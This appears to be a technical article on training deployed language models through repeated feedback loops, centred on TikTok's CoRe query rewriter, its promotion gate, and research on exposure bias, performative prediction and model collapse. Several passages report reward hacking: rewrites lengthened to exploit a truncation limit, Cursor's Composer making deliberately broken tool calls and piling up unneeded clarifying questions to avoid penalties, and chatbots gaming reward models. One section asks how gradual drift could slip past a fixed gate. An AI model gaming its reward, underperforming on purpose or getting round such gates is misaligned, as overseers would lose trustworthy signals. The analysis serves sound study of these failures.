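Clicks alone would also have rewarded some videos that TikTok doesn't want to promote. Before scoring, the team removes the 2% of clicked videos with the highest scores for sexual or sensitive content. Training without this filter gave slightly higher rewards and a 0.5% higher rate of safety flags.

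### Why not GRPO?

The team pairs the two best of the 30 rewrites with the two worst and discards any pair whose rewards are too close. If the user's own query beats all 30 by a set margin, it instead becomes the preferred text in four pairs, each against a randomly chosen rewrite. CoRe therefore learns to copy the query when copying works best, whereas the SAGE rewriter lost reward for copying. After the initial training, the rewrite earned a higher reward than the user's query on only 58.9% of test searches, up from 47.6% for the untrained model.

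GRPO would compute a training update from all 30 rewrites. CoRe's rewrites are so short that these updates take longer than generating the text, so using only the best and worst rewrites saves most of the computation. GRPO also needs fresh rewrites from the latest policy at every step, whereas CoRe samples and scores all its rewrites at the start of a training round. The initial training had four such rounds on about 2.4 million searches, or about 72 million rewrites to score per round. TikTok can do this scoring at quiet times of day, which helps because the relevance model also serves live searches.

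This approach is called *semi-online* training. It lies between offline training, in which the model that writes the examples never changes, and online training, in which it changes at every step. The drawback is that the policy keeps changing while its examples stay the same. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*.

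| Training | Mathematics problems solved | Win rate on general instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, examples refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Refreshing every 100 steps worked just as well for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, but it was too unstable to use for general instructions, where a reward model scored the answers.

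Wen and colleagues cite this study to justify their method, but it supports a much faster schedule than theirs. CoRe refreshes its rewrites once per round, and a round can last thousands of steps, so each weekly run resembles the offline training that performed worst. Starting each week from the newly promoted model probably makes up much of the difference, as repeated rounds did in other experiments.

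Plain DPO was also unstable over long runs. It compares the preferred rewrite only with the rejected one, so the loss can fall while both become less likely. In a test run of 10,000 steps, the average log-probability of the preferred rewrites fell from −20 to −100. The team therefore added two smaller terms to the loss. One trains the model on whether each rewrite is good or bad by itself, and the other trains it to imitate the preferred rewrite. With this mixture, called mixed preference optimisation, the log-probability rose to −10. Rewards improved only slightly, from 1.89 to 1.93 in an offline comparison, so the main benefit is stability.

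### The rewrites that grew too long

In a pilot before the five-month period, the average rewrite got slightly longer each week, and the share cut off at the 30-token limit rose sharply. The rewards kept improving throughout, so watching them alone would not have revealed the problem. The team found it by monitoring length and cut-offs.

The team inspected the rewrites and found two causes. First, the rewriter had learned to hedge by adding phrases that covered several things the user might have meant. The relevance model slightly favours texts that share words with a video, and clicked videos tend to cover more meanings than ignored ones, so hedging raised S_pos more than S_neg. The second cause was the limit. The relevance model scores only the first 30 tokens, so cutting off an overlong rewrite did not lower its score.

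The team responded by multiplying the reward by two penalties:

min(25 / L, 1)^0.05 × 0.98^c

L is the rewrite's length in tokens, and c is 1 if the limit cut it off and 0 otherwise. A rewrite of 25 tokens or fewer that ends by itself keeps its full reward. One that reaches the limit keeps 97.1%, the lowest share possible. If hedging raised a reward from 1.37 to 1.42, the reward would still be above 1.37 after the penalty. The penalty works mainly because training uses the order of the 30 rewrites, and when their rewards are close, a 3% reduction can move a rewrite out of the top two.

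To test the penalty, the team trained two models on the same week of data and compared them on the next week's data. The promotion gate also uses the seven measures below.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Match with clicked videos (S_pos) | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Match with clicked ÷ match with random videos | 11.38 | 11.83 |
| Uncertainty over the ten likeliest next tokens (entropy) | 0.441 | 0.508 |
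| Average improbability of the tokens written (surprisal) | 0.218 | 0.254 |
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites cut off | 82% | 38% |

The penalty shortened the rewrites, though more than a third still hit the limit. Because the main reward includes the penalty, having fewer rewrites cut off would alone raise it by about 1.3%, which is almost exactly the gain in the table. The rise in S_pos does show that the rewrites match clicked videos better. But the main reward divides by the match with ignored videos, so that match must have risen by roughly as much.

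Growing output length is a common problem in this kind of training, and Lanchantin and colleagues also saw it when they trained against a reward model. *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) describes a system that recommends search queries and trains through repeated rounds of DPO against a click predictor. Its outputs also grew longer, and the remedy was to build each pair from a good and a bad text of similar length. This removes most of the incentive to write longer texts, whereas CoRe only penalises length.

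### What a new model must pass

To go live, a new CoRe model must beat the current one on all three reward-like measures (the first three rows of the table). The other four are *stability* measures, and each must stay within set bounds. Low entropy suggests that the rewriter has become rigid, and unusual surprisal suggests that training has gone badly wrong. The other two would show if the long rewrites had returned.

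Over five months the team trained 20 new models, and the gate promoted 16. It rejected three because of the stability measures and one because the main reward had fallen. Wen and colleagues say that a gate with only the reward-like measures would also have promoted the three unstable models, which would bring the total to 19. This is expected, because training directly raises those measures.

It is harder to say whether they protected users. The reward-like measures were flat for all three rejected models, and the problem did not return the following week, so the gate may have stopped either real faults or ordinary fluctuations. The pilot is stronger evidence for monitoring stability. Wen and colleagues credit the automated gate with detecting the long rewrites and recovering from them, but in their detailed account, people diagnosed the fault and changed the reward.

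### Adding to the search engine without replacing any of it

Running a seven-billion-parameter model while the user waits would be too slow, so TikTok generates the rewrite shortly after a search and stores it for the next time someone makes the same search after the same video. More than 90% of the searches CoRe is meant to affect have a stored rewrite. For the rest, the engine ranks videos as it did before CoRe.

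When there is a rewrite, the engine uses it alongside the original query at three stages. An additional retriever searches with the rewrite and adds its videos to the candidates. The rough ranking and the final ranking then each multiply in a relevance score for the rewrite. Wen and colleagues contrast this with the video-search rewriter in *When & How to Write for Personalized Demand-aware Query Rewriting* (2026), which also runs in parallel but only at the retrieval stage. That paper warns that a person's past interests can distort an unrelated query, a risk that applies to CoRe as well.

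Suppose the person who watched the parka clip wants to know how to wash a car. The rewrite gives a car video a relevance of 0.5 and a parka video 0.9, so the parka video would rank first if the engine used only the rewrite. If the engine also multiplies these scores by the original query's scores, say 0.8 for the car video and 0.3 for the parka video, the car video ranks first with 0.40 to the parka video's 0.27.

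When the team tried replacing the original signal in the final ranking, some engagement measures improved, but more unsafe content appeared, and results got worse for searches that the rewriter had misread.

Wen and colleagues overstate the rewriter's safety when they write that adding it is, in the limit, "never worse than not adding it". That is true when the rewrite is missing, but a wrong rewrite can do harm. If the original query had given the parka video 0.6, the video would have won by 0.54 to 0.40.

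### The two launches

TikTok launched CoRe in two steps and tested each on randomly assigned users, with 10% to 30% of users in each group. The first step used the rewrites only in the final ranking, and the team compared it with a search engine that had no rewriter. The second also used them in the two earlier stages, and the team compared it with the first.

In both launches, people changed their query significantly less often, which suggests that more of them found what they wanted on the first attempt. The first launch also significantly improved clicks, long views, average relevance, a safety measure and human raters' side-by-side preferences. The second improved all of these further.

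Wen and colleagues don't publish the size of these effects, and on a platform as large as TikTok even a tiny change can be statistically significant. The results cover only searches that had a rewrite, so the effect on search as a whole is smaller. The human preferences are the most useful result, because average relevance comes from the same kind of model that CoRe trains against.

Both tests measured the value of having a rewriter, but neither compared a rewriter retrained every week with one left unchanged for five months, so the benefit of weekly retraining remains unmeasured.

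### Daily and five-hourly retraining

*AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao's shopping app before the user has typed anything. Its reward includes the click probability predicted by Taobao's live ranker. Every day Taobao retrains the ranker on the latest clicks, then trains the language model against the updated ranker. In a ten-day test, the version with daily updates had consistently higher click-through rates than the version without them. This is good evidence that daily updates help in the short run, but ten days is too short to reveal slow drift like that TikTok saw in its pilot.

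Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its coding model, Composer, even more often, releasing new versions as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The reward comes directly from users' responses, without a ranker. Each version must pass a set of tests before release. In a live comparison, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in their code.

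Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make a broken call whenever it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures. It noticed the excess questions because the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the reward.

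Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use, because users notice when the work isn't done. This is plausible for code, since users can see whether it runs, but less convincing for flattery, which users of GPT-4o seemed to like.

### Could the rewriter get past a fixed gate?

CoRe's gate compares each new model with the one before it. The published charts plot only these weekly differences, which Wen and colleagues say the gate uses. If the stability bounds also apply to weekly differences, a slow enough change will always pass. For example, a bound that allowed the average rewrite to grow by 0.3 tokens a week would let it grow by almost five tokens over 16 promotions. Also comparing each new model with the first one would catch such gradual changes with little extra work.

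The rewriter isn't trained on the gate's verdicts, and the gate rejects few models, so there is little selection for models that exploit it. The greater risk is a fault that none of the seven measures covers. All three reward-like measures depend on the relevance model, so they would miss any exploit that raises that model's scores for clicked videos. The stability measures would miss it too if the text had normal length and variety.

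In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) show how readily new faults replace old ones. They trained a counselling chatbot against a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%, and the chatbot's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. When they trained a story-writing model the same way, nearly all its stories ended up containing the word "galactic".

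The researchers then added 15,000 examples of the counselling faults to the reward model's training data and started again. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and the faults were mostly different. The new reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the old one, so that test did not predict either result.

Their own method, Dynalize, updates the checks during training. Every five training steps, a language model reviews 32 recent replies for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward, and may write one new penalty. A second language model applies the current penalties to every reply. With this method the counselling score still fell, from a peak of 3.92 to 3.80 at the end, but the decline was smaller. Dynalize can act only on habits that have already appeared. TikTok could run a similar review of each week's rewrites before promotion, to look for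 faults that nobody had thought to measure.

### When the scoring model changes too

In early March, TikTok upgraded the relevance model that supplies CoRe's reward. That week's model was trained on the old scores, but the gate tested it with the new ones. Its lead over the current model in main reward jumped to about 0.07, while its ratio of clicked to random matches fell about 0.6 below the current model's. The results returned to normal in later weeks.

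That fall should have blocked the new model under the published rule. But none of the four recorded rejections matches this case, since three had flat reward-like measures and the fourth had a lower main reward. Either the team made an exception or the rule is looser than they describe.

Wen and colleagues don't say what data the relevance model learns from or whether TikTok retrained it at other times. If it learns from clicks on search results, CoRe's rewrites now influence the model that scores them. The rewrites certainly influence the logs, because since the second launch CoRe has helped choose which videos appear. The original query still brings in other videos, which should keep the logs more varied than if CoRe had replaced it. The random videos don't depend on what people saw, but there are only five per search and almost all are irrelevant, so they won't reveal a good video that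 nobody was shown.

*TAGR* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that selects live streams for advertising, in which the generator and reward model are even more closely connected. Both learn continually from the same user activity. They also share some internal representations, but the generator's training cannot alter these while the reward model is scoring. This blocks one direct way to manipulate the reward, though the generator can still affect the reward model through the user activity it produces.

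Taobao's system, which runs on a daily schedule, has the same indirect route. Its language model is the only source of 79.3% of the searches it suggests, so in that part of the app the ranker gets clicks on those searches only if the language model suggests them.

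## What happens when the language model's output shapes its next training data?

In the deployment loop, shoppers can click only on the advertisements they see, which depend partly on the language model's text. The next reward model may therefore score an advertisement low because nobody clicked on it, even though nobody saw it. Researchers call this *exposure bias*. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes a feedback loop in which an unbalanced log leads to unbalanced recommendations, which make the next log even more unbalanced.

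### How a lucky advertisement shuts out a better one

Suppose the language model can write parka advertisements in a plain style or a detailed style. Shoppers click on the plain ads 10% of the time and the detailed ads 12% of the time. The shop doesn't know these rates, so it shows each style 100 times and compares the clicks. With so few views, the detailed style gets fewer clicks than the plain one about 29% of the time.

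If the shop then shows only the apparent winner, it never corrects the mistake. The detailed style's record stays at, say, 8 clicks from 100 views, while the plain style continues to get clicks on about 10% of views. The click predictor is now accurate about every advertisement that shoppers see, and training makes the language model use the detailed style less. At 10,000 views a week, the shop loses about 200 clicks a week compared with showing the detailed style, and it can't detect the loss from its log.

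A shop that keeps comparing the two styles' recorded rates can still switch to the better style if the first test was less misleading. For example, if the detailed style had recorded 11% and the plain one 13%, the plain style's rate would drift down towards 10%, and the shop would switch once it fell below 11%. A longer first test also helps, since with 1,000 views of each style the worse one leads only about 7% of the time.

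Choosing the style at random for a small share of traffic is the more reliable fix. If that share is 5%, the dropped style gets 250 of the 10,000 weekly views. If the first choice was wrong, the detailed style gets 1,000 new views in four weeks, and the chance that it still looks worse is about 3%. Switching to it then brings in about 190 extra clicks a week. If the first choice was right, the random views lose about 5 clicks a week, or 0.4% of the total.

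Random exploration does more harm when some of the options are terrible, and it works badly when there are many options. With 1,000 styles, the same 500 random views a week would give each style one view every two weeks on average. *Bandit* algorithms explore more selectively. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to the estimated click rate of options with few views. Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each option based on its record, then shows the option with the highest draw.

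When it uses the random views, the shop also has to compare clicks per view, not total clicks. In the first week the plain style gets 975 clicks and the detailed one 30, so a reward based on click counts would still favour the plain style. Random traffic can test only texts that exist. If the language model has almost stopped writing the detailed style, the shop has to bring it back another way, such as by sampling from an older version of the model.

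### When does retraining settle down?

In that example shoppers' tastes stayed the same and only the shop's knowledge was wrong. But predictions can also change the behaviour they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative* and give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default.

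Their simplest example fits a brand that becomes more appealing as shoppers see more of it. Say its appeal is 1 without promotion, and promotion adds e times the score x that the click predictor gives it. Retraining then sets the new score to the appeal that the shop observes:

x′ = 1 + e · x

| Retraining round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with e = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
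| Score with e = 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | 25.96 |

With e = 0.5, the gap between the score and 2 halves every round, so the score approaches 2. With e = 1.2, each increase is 1.2 times the previous one, so the score grows without bound. A real click rate can't exceed 100%, so a real brand's score would stop rising at some point, perhaps once the brand appeared on every page.

The general condition involves three quantities. The *sensitivity* ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The *curvature* γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The *smoothness* β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. It therefore converges to a single point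 whenever

ε < γ / β

In the brand example β and γ are equal, so the condition is e < 1. The theorem requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere as a function of the model's parameters. A neural network's loss generally doesn't, so the theorem can't be used to predict whether weekly or daily retraining at TikTok or Taobao will settle.

Repeated retraining can also produce predictions that never settle. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts at least ½ and 1 when it predicts less, so the retrained predictions alternate between 0 and 1. A headline word that attracts clicks only while it is rare could produce a similar cycle.

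### Why a stable model can be a bad one

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it has produced leaves it unchanged. The shop that had settled on the plain style was in much the same position. Its predictor matched everything in the log, but the shop was still losing 200 clicks a week.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how a stable prediction can differ from the best one, and their example can be adapted to shopping. Suppose half of all shoppers would choose a parka 70% of the time, and the other half would do so 30% of the time. A prediction shifts this probability by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. For the first group, the stable prediction is 75%, because shoppers then choose a parka exactly 75% of the time. But the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 83%, although these shoppers then choose a parka only 77% of the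 time. The exaggerated prediction makes their choices more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. "Best" here means lowest error, and a shopper might well prefer that the shop not try to influence them.

The gap is small in that example (an error of 0.183 against 0.188), and Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best models lie close together when feedback is weak enough. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a problem in which the only stable model is the worst one. In one version, the model has a single parameter θ, the data respond with z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. For any fixed z, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so each retraining shrinks θ by a quarter, from 10 to 7.5 to 5.6 and on towards 0. Once the data have responded, the loss is −0.25θ², which rises from −25 to −14 to −8 and approaches 0, its highest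 possible value, even though each update lowered the loss on the latest data. The problem is artificial, and the proof shows only that this can happen.

Hardt (2026) is more optimistic in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. If a click depends 90% on where the platform ranked an item and 10% on the item's quality, retraining still ends up ranking by quality. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so half is gone after about seven rounds and 95% after about 28. Hardt also proves that a penalty on large scores can stabilise feedback that would otherwise make scores grow without limit. A penalty of the right size changes the brand's update to x′ = (1 + 1.2x) / 1.5, which settles at 3.3. A brand with a natural appeal of 2 instead of 1 would settle at 6.7, so the scores are inflated but the brands are still in the right order.

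This doesn't contradict the lock-in example, because Hardt assumes unlimited data and requires every item to keep getting some views, which random traffic can supply. Items also stay in order of quality only if promotion helps them all equally. Under Hardt's formula for unequal effects, a product with quality 1 and feedback 0.8 settles at 5, while a better product with quality 2 and feedback 0.5 settles at 4. The "stable signal" is whatever attracts clicks regardless of ranking, which may be a misleading discount.

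A shop can estimate the strength of its feedback from two rounds of retraining. With e = 0.5, the brand's score rises by 1 in the first round and by 0.5 in the second, and dividing the second change by the first gives e. The shop could then set the score directly to its stable value of 2. The calculation would fail if winter arrived between the two rounds.

### When interests run to extremes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model the shopper in more detail. A user's interest in an item, μ, can be any number, and the user clicks with probability 1 / (1 + e^−μ), where e is now the usual mathematical constant. An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, and an interest of 1 gives 73%. In their simulation, a click changes the user's interest by a small step δ, and ignoring the item changes it by the same amount in the other direction.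 If δ is 0.01, someone with an interest of 1 gains 0.0046 per view on average, and someone with an interest of −1 loses as much. Repeated exposure therefore strengthens both mild likes and mild dislikes.

To define degeneracy, the researchers measure the distance between the user's current interests and the original ones:

‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = √( Σ_a (μ_t(a) − μ_0(a))² )

Interests are *weakly degenerate* if this distance eventually exceeds any limit, even if it later shrinks. They are *strongly degenerate* if the distance goes to infinity. Jiang and colleagues prove that interests are strongly degenerate when steps are limited in size and, once interests are extreme, the average step moves them further outwards by at least some fixed amount.

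Weak degeneracy is easy to satisfy, since chance alone will eventually carry even a self-correcting interest arbitrarily far. Interest is self-correcting for about half the items in the simulation. Their δ is negative, so clicks reduce interest, as when someone tires of a song. The average step pulls interest in these items back towards 0, although the paper says that interest in every simulated item runs to an extreme. The main results come from the other half.

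The simulated recommender showed five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly degenerated faster than one using Thompson sampling or UCB, and one that chose items at random degenerated slowest. The accurate recommender keeps showing the user's five favourites, the user usually clicks on them, and each click strengthens the preference. A less accurate recommender shows a wider range of items, so the user's interest in each one changes less. Making the click predictor more accurate is a sensible fix when the reward mispredicts clicks, but it can speed up degeneration.

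Random exploration is one of the two remedies the paper recommends, but its effect depends on the amount. Adding a little noise to the exact recommender sped up degeneration, because it introduced items that strengthened interest even faster than the original favourites. Larger amounts slowed degeneration. Even purely random recommendations from a fixed pool led to slow degeneration. The 5% of random traffic that rescued the detailed advertisements would therefore correct the shop's estimates but might not protect shoppers' tastes.

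The other remedy is to keep adding items to the pool, which limits how often the user sees any one of them, provided the recommender shows the new ones. Under random recommendations, an original item gets about 500 views in 10,000 steps if the pool stays at 100 items. It gets about 130 if the pool grows with the square root of time to 600, and about 6 if five new items arrive at every step. UCB almost stopped degenerating at the slower growth rate because it always recommends new items first, while Thompson sampling needed the faster rate. The exact recommender degenerated at both rates because it mostly kept recommending the items it already ranked highest.

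### Evidence from real users

All of that is theory and simulation with one artificial user, and there is less evidence from real platforms. *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020) found that users who followed a shopping platform's recommendations clicked on a narrowing range of products. The effect was weaker in what they bought, so a reward based on clicks would probably reflect more of the narrowing than one based on purchases. The recommender may not have caused all of the narrowing, because people who follow recommendations may differ in other ways from people who ignore them.

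In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) tested a remedy on a large live video service. Showing less potentially objectionable content raised engagement by up to 2%. Breaking a loop therefore needn't reduce engagement, though the engagement figure doesn't measure how far the loop had changed anyone's interests.

In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) tried to estimate a recommender's influence from ratings alone. Their influence score was 0.27 for Netflix and 0.38 for the largest set of film ratings from the recommendation site MovieLens, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for two sets of joke ratings. The method assumes that the recommender's effects are limited and can't dominate the data, so it would be least reliable for the strongest feedback loops.

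Much of the remaining evidence comes from offline simulation. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) found that repeated recommendation increasingly favoured popular items, reduced variety, and generally affected users in minority groups more strongly. According to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), researchers evaluate most proposed repairs on a single round of training and testing instead of simulating repeated rounds, so their results can't show what happens after retraining.

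### Does a text generator widen the choice?

A language model can keep writing new advertisements indefinitely without necessarily growing the pool of items as Jiang and colleagues recommend. An "item" in their model can be a whole category, so a thousand new parka advertisements in the same tone may count as one. A query rewriter can't add products, but it widens the choice when it finds products that the shopper's own words would have missed, and narrows it when it turns every coat query into "down parka".

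From the start, language models also tend to write less varied text than people do. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) cites a comparison in which model-written text was significantly less diverse than human writing, especially on creative tasks. *Argument Collapse* (2026) cites several studies in which writing or revising with a language model made texts less varied.

Training on a model's own output can narrow the range further, which is called *model collapse*. Suppose the shop trains its next language model on 1,000 advertisements from the current one. A style that the current model uses once in 1,000 texts will be missing from that sample 37% of the time, in which case a model that copied the sample exactly would never use that style. Fresh human text counteracts this. Hardt proves that if a tenth of each round's data is human and the rest comes from the latest model, the distance from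 human text shrinks by 10% a round. The distance shrinks much more slowly if the company also keeps all its old generated data. The proof again assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't cover styles that disappear by chance.

Training on outputs selected by a reward narrows the language model's output much faster than plain copying does. Suppose the model writes half its advertisements in a plain style and half in a detailed style, and each new version trains on the higher-scoring text from each pair. If the reward always prefers the plain style, a detailed text is selected only when both texts in the pair are detailed. The detailed style's share therefore falls from 50% to 25%, then to 6%, and to 0.4% after three rounds.

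Text can converge without any retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated a language model that answers questions using retrieved documents, some of which it had written itself. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%), the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. In one experiment, only 22% of answer pairs were paraphrases at the start. A single document written by the model was enough to trigger this convergence.

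Repeatedly rewriting documents to please a ranker barely made them more alike in a simulation by Gao, Su and colleagues (2026). *CHASE* modelled website owners competing for a place in AI-written answers. In each of 20 rounds, a Gemini model ranked documents on six kinds of subject, and a simple classifier picked out the five features, such as length or the density of statistics, that best distinguished the top tenth. GPT-5.4-mini then rewrote about 29% of the other documents to resemble the top tenth on those features. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the score for video game documents rose from 0.334 to 0.348, while the score for retail documents fell from 0.731 to 0.720. However, the scale mostly reflects what a document is about, and the rewriter was told to keep the facts, so a shared tone might hardly affect the score.

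The competition made the winning features a weaker sign of quality, as judged by a Claude model. The correlation between resembling the winners and being good was already weak, and it fell on all six subjects, from 0.20 to 0.10 for web pages and from 0.11 to 0.06 for retail. When the rewriter aimed at randomly chosen features instead, the retail correlation didn't fall. Average quality hardly changed in several subjects and rose in retail.

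### Do rankers prefer machine-written text?

If rankers favour text written by language models, a generator's output gets extra exposure whether or not it is better. Several studies from 2024 onwards reported this preference in neural retrievers and called it *source bias*. Later work traces it to the retrievers' training.

In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) mixed human passages with Llama 2 rewrites of them and counted how often each kind of correct passage ranked first. The table shows the results for one retriever, Contriever, on questions from Google users. MS MARCO is a widely used collection of web searches with labelled answers.

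| What Contriever trained on | Human passage first | Machine passage first |
|---|---|---|
| No labelled questions | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| The Google questions with human passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| The Google questions with machine passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

The last two rows matter most for a deployment loop, because the retriever learned to prefer whichever kind of text it had trained on. A shop whose logs fill with its own advertisements may therefore train a ranker that favours them. Xion and Nejdl warn of such a loop but tested only one round of it. One of their four retrievers still preferred human-written passages after training on machine-written ones.

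Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on labelled search data favoured machine-generated text in all 70 retriever-dataset pairs, though not always significantly. The other eight had mixed preferences, and some strongly favoured human text. When the researchers trained three of those eight on MS MARCO, 34 of the 42 results moved towards machine-generated text.

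The two papers disagree about the reason. Huang and colleagues found that machine-written passages and passages labelled as relevant both tend to be more predictable to a language model than other passages, so retrievers could learn to treat predictability as a sign of relevance. Xion and Nejdl tested this directly and found that retrievers preferred the more predictable of two matching passages only about half the time. Huang and colleagues' own correlations between predictability and retrieval score are tiny (−0.02 to −0.03), so predictability can explain very little. They have better evidence that, inside the retriever, the difference between relevant and irrelevant passages points in a similar direction to the difference between machine-written and human-written ones. Removing that direction reduced the bias, as did choosing the irrelevant training examples more carefully.

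*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that word-counting retrievers such as BM25 do not consistently rank LLM-generated text above human-written text, or the reverse. Replacing a neural retriever with BM25 might therefore weaken this part of the loop, but search results would be somewhat worse.

Even a modest preference for machine-written text can add up over repeated rounds. In a controlled experiment in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), machine-written text made up 67% of the available documents but over 80% of the search results, which doubled its odds from two to one to more than four to one. If those results became the next round's collection and the odds doubled again, the share would reach 89%, but the experiment didn't test this. The accuracy of answers based on the results stayed stable, so a company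 that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the shift.

*Source Echo Chamber* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2024) follows the same process through a recommender. Machine-written text enters the pool of items, then users' histories, and finally the data that train the next recommender.

### Retraining both models

None of these experiments trained both the generator and the ranker on clicks on their own output. Gao, Su and colleagues kept the ranker fixed, Xion and Nejdl retrained the retriever on a fixed set of texts, and *RAG Collapse* retrained nothing. Wolf and colleagues retrained both a policy and its reward model, but used a fixed judge instead of shoppers.

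Taobao's daily retraining of its language model and ranker comes closest to testing this feedback loop, but the ten-day trial was too short to show whether the suggestions would become narrower. A company could test this by keeping a small group of shoppers on the original language model and comparing them with other shoppers after six months. That group would need its own ranker, trained only on its own clicks, because a shared ranker would learn from clicks on the retrained model's suggestions and affect what both groups see.

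Such a comparison would still miss people who leave. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues) points out that if a language model keeps serving one group of users badly, the company will collect fewer queries from that group. The next model then has even less data about what those users want. Random traffic can't correct this, because it reaches only people who still use the service.
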